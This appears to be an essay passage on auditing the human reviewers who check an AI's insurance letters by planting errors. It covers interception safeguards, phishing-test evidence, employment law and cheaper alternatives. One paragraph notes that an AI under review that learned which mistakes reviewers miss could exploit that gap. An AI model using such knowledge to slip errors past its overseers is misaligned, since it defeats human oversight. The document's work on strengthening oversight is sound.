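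The tester does not always need to know as much as the AI, because adding an error to a correct answer is easier than producing one. For code, the tester can write a check that the original passes and the altered version fails. For a mathematical proof, software can confirm that the original is valid and the altered version isn't. In both cases, the tester knows the altered version contains an error without being able to write the original.

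Reviewers may reasonably describe an error differently from the answer key. In the science part of *FindTheFlaws*, an AI model's answer matched the expert's on the first error only 79% of the time, even when the model was given both the correct and the flawed solution. A tester should therefore accept any valid objection, even one worded differently from the key.

Testers can plant only mistakes that somebody has thought of. If an AI starts making mistakes that no person would recognise, reviewers could have excellent scores and still miss all of them. Testers could reduce this problem a little by using forecasts, or predictions of laboratory results, that an AI made before anyone knew the outcome. Once the outcome is known, they could show the prediction to reviewers who haven't yet heard the result. Any errors would then be the AI's own, and testers could grade the reviewers against what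 actually happened.

Having an AI write the planted errors could cut the time per error from an hour to a few minutes, but testers should not use the system under review for this. Writing the errors could teach it what its reviewers look for, and if it also received the scores, it would have a record of which mistakes they miss.

### Keeping planted errors from getting out

When a reviewer approves a letter with a planted error, the insurer has to stop the letter from being sent, without letting the reviewer know it was a test. It could show the reviewer the usual confirmation but hold every approved letter for an hour before posting it. During that hour, the posting system would check the letter's number against a list that only the testers can see, and replace any planted letter with the correct version. The hold has to apply to all letters, because reviewers would soon notice if only the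 planted ones were delayed.

If the system can't read the testers' list, it should post nothing until it can. Every copy of the planted version needs a permanent mark so that nobody later uses it to train the AI or includes it in the company's statistics.

Planted errors can still reach customers despite the safeguards, but the extra risk can be small. At one planted error per reviewer per week, the company plants about 1,000 a year, and the reviewers miss 300 of them. If the interception fails once in 1,000 times, about one planted error will reach a customer every three years. Over the same three years, the reviewers will let through about 900 real errors. Planting errors in 5% of letters would send about 15 planted errors a year to customers at the same miss rate, which is much harder to defend.

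Customers can still object that the company is deliberately creating a risk they never agreed to. The company's best reply is that it can limit the damage by planting only errors that it could put right with an apology and a corrected letter. It can also use fictional customers, although reviewers may find these easier to recognise. A company that learned about its 300 missed errors a year and did nothing would have no good reply, because it would have taken the risk for no benefit.

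Interception works only if some time passes between the approval and its consequences. A doctor may act on an AI's recommendation while the patient is still in the room, and an AI agent may carry out an action the moment somebody approves it. Even a brief false entry in a real patient's record is dangerous, because a nurse unaware of the test might act on it. In such cases, the tester should use a fictional patient or a copy of the system. If neither can be made convincing, a declared simulation is better.

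### Telling people that tests exist

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent four patches to the people who review changes to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. They were studying whether deliberately flawed changes could get through, and the reviewers had not agreed to take part. The university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) apologises for the project. One of the patches turned out to be valid, and none got past review.

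The patches did little technical harm, but they destroyed the reviewers' trust in the university. According to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), a Linux Foundation board examined every known earlier contribution that Linux had accepted from the researchers. One reader commented that the board's report thanked 85 developers for this work. Another pointed out that a reviewer had wasted time trying to mentor a contributor who was acting in bad faith.

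One reader thought the outrage excessive because his own employer regularly sent staff fake scam emails without asking. Another replied that somebody senior would have authorised those emails, and that staff had probably accepted such monitoring as a condition of their jobs. That distinction seems right. Both kinds of test deceive people, but an employer is responsible for its reviewers' work and can repair any damage afterwards, while the Minnesota researchers were using other people's time. An AI company should therefore keep planted errors within its own review process. If its engineers contribute code to a public project, the testers must remove any planted fault before the code leaves the company.

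The fake emails are a useful precedent because employers have tested very large numbers of people with them. They are harmless imitations of phishing emails, which pose as messages from a trusted sender to get someone to click a harmful link. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of these tests at UC San Diego Health, which sent one a month to 19,789 employees. The employees knew about the tests, but not when they would happen, and the organisation had assured them that the results would not affect their employment.

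General notice did not make the tests useless, since 56% of the employees still clicked on at least one fake link. The study had no group that was unaware of the tests, so it can't show how many more people would have clicked without the notice. But a reviewer who knows that some of this year's letters contain planted errors still has to read today's 200 without knowing whether any of them do, and most likely none do.

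The results also depended heavily on the email's content. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June could have mistaken the difference between the emails for a huge improvement by its staff. An insurer that wants to compare one quarter with the next should therefore plant errors of similar difficulty in both.

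It is more doubtful whether these tests teach people anything. Employees who clicked on a link got a training page, except for a control group, who got an error message. On average, the trained groups failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Showing people the email that had fooled them, with the warning signs marked, did not consistently work better than general advice. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that a third of the users closed the page immediately.

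Reviewers might care more about a mistake in their main job than about an email, but the insurer shouldn't count on a pop-up message to improve their reviewing. When most reviewers miss the same error, changing the screen or the workload would probably help more.

Employees' accounts of phishing tests are mixed. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees described the tests as a chance to learn and a reminder to stay vigilant. However, people who volunteer for interviews may be happier about the tests than their colleagues. Other studies found that too many warnings caused stress and fatigue. Online raters have more reason to complain, since some projects block them for wrong answers to gold questions.

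### What employment law allows

Complete secrecy would be hard to justify in the UK. The ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers* defines covert monitoring as monitoring designed so that workers don't know it is happening, and reserves it for exceptional circumstances such as suspected crime. The regulator also suggests mystery shopping for people who review AI decisions. An employer can follow both pieces of guidance by telling reviewers that it plants errors and why, and keeping secret only which cases contain them.

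The ICO also expects employers to ask workers for their views before introducing monitoring, and to let them see and challenge the results. Those challenges can expose mistakes in the answer key. If the monitoring could cost workers money, for example through performance management, the employer may first have to formally assess the risks to them.

French law takes a similar approach. A self-service restaurant company dismissed an employee after he took a payment from a mystery customer without giving a receipt. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court for employment disputes, held that the employer could use the result in disciplinary proceedings because it had told staff about the method beforehand, in a posted notice explaining how the mystery customers worked and what they were for. The law firm CMS comments in *Le recours à un client mystère* that judges had previously been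 rather reluctant to accept such evidence.

*Section 2930* of the California Labor Code (2025) requires an employer to give an employee a copy of an outside mystery shopper's report before disciplining them because of it. The rule exempts investigators who work only for that employer, and it concerns shops and services, so it probably wouldn't cover the insurer's reviewers. The insurer could still follow the principle, and a reviewer who faces consequences for missing a planted error should at least be able to see the letter.

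### Tests for learning and tests for punishment

Punishing reviewers for individual misses would be a mistake, if only because even very good reviewers would eventually be punished. A reviewer who misses just 10% of errors has a 99.5% chance of missing at least one of 50 errors.

The consultant Leigh Coney suggests a gentler approach in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*. Companies would occasionally put errors into AI outputs, record whether reviewers caught them, and share the results anonymously with the whole team. This should make reviewers more willing to discuss what they missed. Reporting results by team also makes sense statistically, because the insurer will have a reliable score for the team long before it has one for any individual.

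The strongest objection to complete anonymity is that it could hide a reviewer who approves everything unread. Some threat of consequences may also keep people careful. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which phishing training worked no better than emails warning employees about the consequences of failing future tests.

The insurer could deal with this by using the blind results only to decide who takes a declared test. Suppose it picks anyone who misses ten or more of 20 planted errors. A reviewer who truly misses 70% of errors would be picked 98% of the time, and one who misses 30% would be picked about 5% of the time. With 20 reviewers, the insurer should expect to pick about one typical reviewer by chance each round. That is acceptable when the only consequence is a two-hour test, but it would be too many if those picked lost a bonus.

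A reviewer who also does badly on the declared test needs training or different work. One who does well on it has the ability, so the manager should find out what is going wrong on ordinary days. The insurer has to explain this procedure at the start because, under the ICO's guidance, an employer that collects information for one purpose can't simply start using it for another. Reviewers who had been promised a learning exercise would also have good reason to feel cheated.

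### Alternatives that need less deception

A hard declared test takes less staff time than a covert programme. Checking fifty letters, ten of them wrong, would take each reviewer two hours at the usual pace, or 40 hours for the whole team. Making and checking the ten errors would take another 15 hours. The test would produce 200 results, one for each reviewer on each error. But because reviewers would know they were being tested, the results would measure how well they can check letters, not how well they do so in routine work.

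An audit of past decisions uses real errors and deceives nobody, but missed errors are rare, with only about three in every 10,000 approved letters. To find 15, the number that reviewers missed among the 50 planted errors, an auditor would have to reread about 50,000 letters and catch every error. This would take 2,000 hours at the reviewers' pace.

The auditor could find errors faster by starting with customers' complaints or with letters that somebody approved in five seconds. These letters would show which mistakes the AI actually makes and reviewers miss, which a tester needs to know before inventing any. They would not give a miss rate, because they aren't a random sample. Coney also recommends analysing why missed errors looked acceptable.

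Blind second review, in which the second person can't see the first one's verdict, needs no planted errors. Hundl and colleagues report that Houston's firearms section completed 40 of these reviews by the end of 2018. The two examiners reached different conclusions in eight of them, and resolved all eight by discussion, without a third examiner. Those disagreements are useful to know about, but evidence from a real crime has no answer key to show which examiner was right at first.

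*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that did have an answer key. Seven months after 72 examiners had compared pairs of prints, they were given some of the same pairs again without being told. The examiners had originally ruled out a match in 8.8% of comparisons where the prints came from the same finger. When they saw those pairs again, they repeated 30% of the errors. A different examiner would have repeated an estimated 19%. If a second examiner had independently checked every exclusion, both would have wrongly excluded about 1.7% of matching pairs.

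This is a large improvement, but smaller than it would have been if the two examiners had made their mistakes independently. The second would then have repeated only about 9% of the first one's errors. The second examiner was roughly twice as likely as usual to err on a pair the first had got wrong, presumably because some pairs are hard for everyone.

A second answer that contradicts the first does not always correct it. When the original examiners changed their minds about 158 of their errors, they correctly identified the match in only 47 cases, and in most of the others they called the comparison inconclusive. They also made new errors on pairs that they had not wrongly excluded the first time. Somebody therefore has to settle each disagreement, which adds to the cost.

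The insurer would have to hire 20 more reviewers to give every letter a blind second review. If the second reviewer missed 30% of the errors that got past the first, fewer than two wrong letters a week would go out instead of six. If shared weaknesses doubled that miss rate to 60%, as they roughly did for the fingerprint examiners, between three and four would go out. Either way, second review would prevent harm that planted errors only measure. But few companies will pay to have every letter reviewed twice, and a second review of only a small sample finds almost nothing when errors are this rare.

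| Method | Staff hours | What the insurer gets |
|---|---|---|
| 50 blind planted errors | 90 | The miss rate in ordinary work, for errors the tester thought of |
| Declared test for all 20 reviewers | 55 | How well they check when they know it is a test |
| Audit of 1,000 approved letters | 40 | About 0.3 missed errors, all of them real |
| Blind second review of 1,000 letters | 40 | About 0.2 missed errors caught before posting, plus disagreements to settle |

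The insurer would do best to start by auditing complaints to learn what real errors look like, and then imitate them in a declared test. If the reviewers miss 30% of the errors even when they know they are being tested, the insurer can deal with that problem before starting a covert programme. If they miss only 10%, it could plant similar errors in their ordinary work to see whether they do as well there. A much higher miss rate would suggest that the reviewers can find the errors but that something about the daily work gets in the way. The insurer couldn't tell from this alone whether the cause was the rarity of errors, the pace or the fact that nobody was watching.
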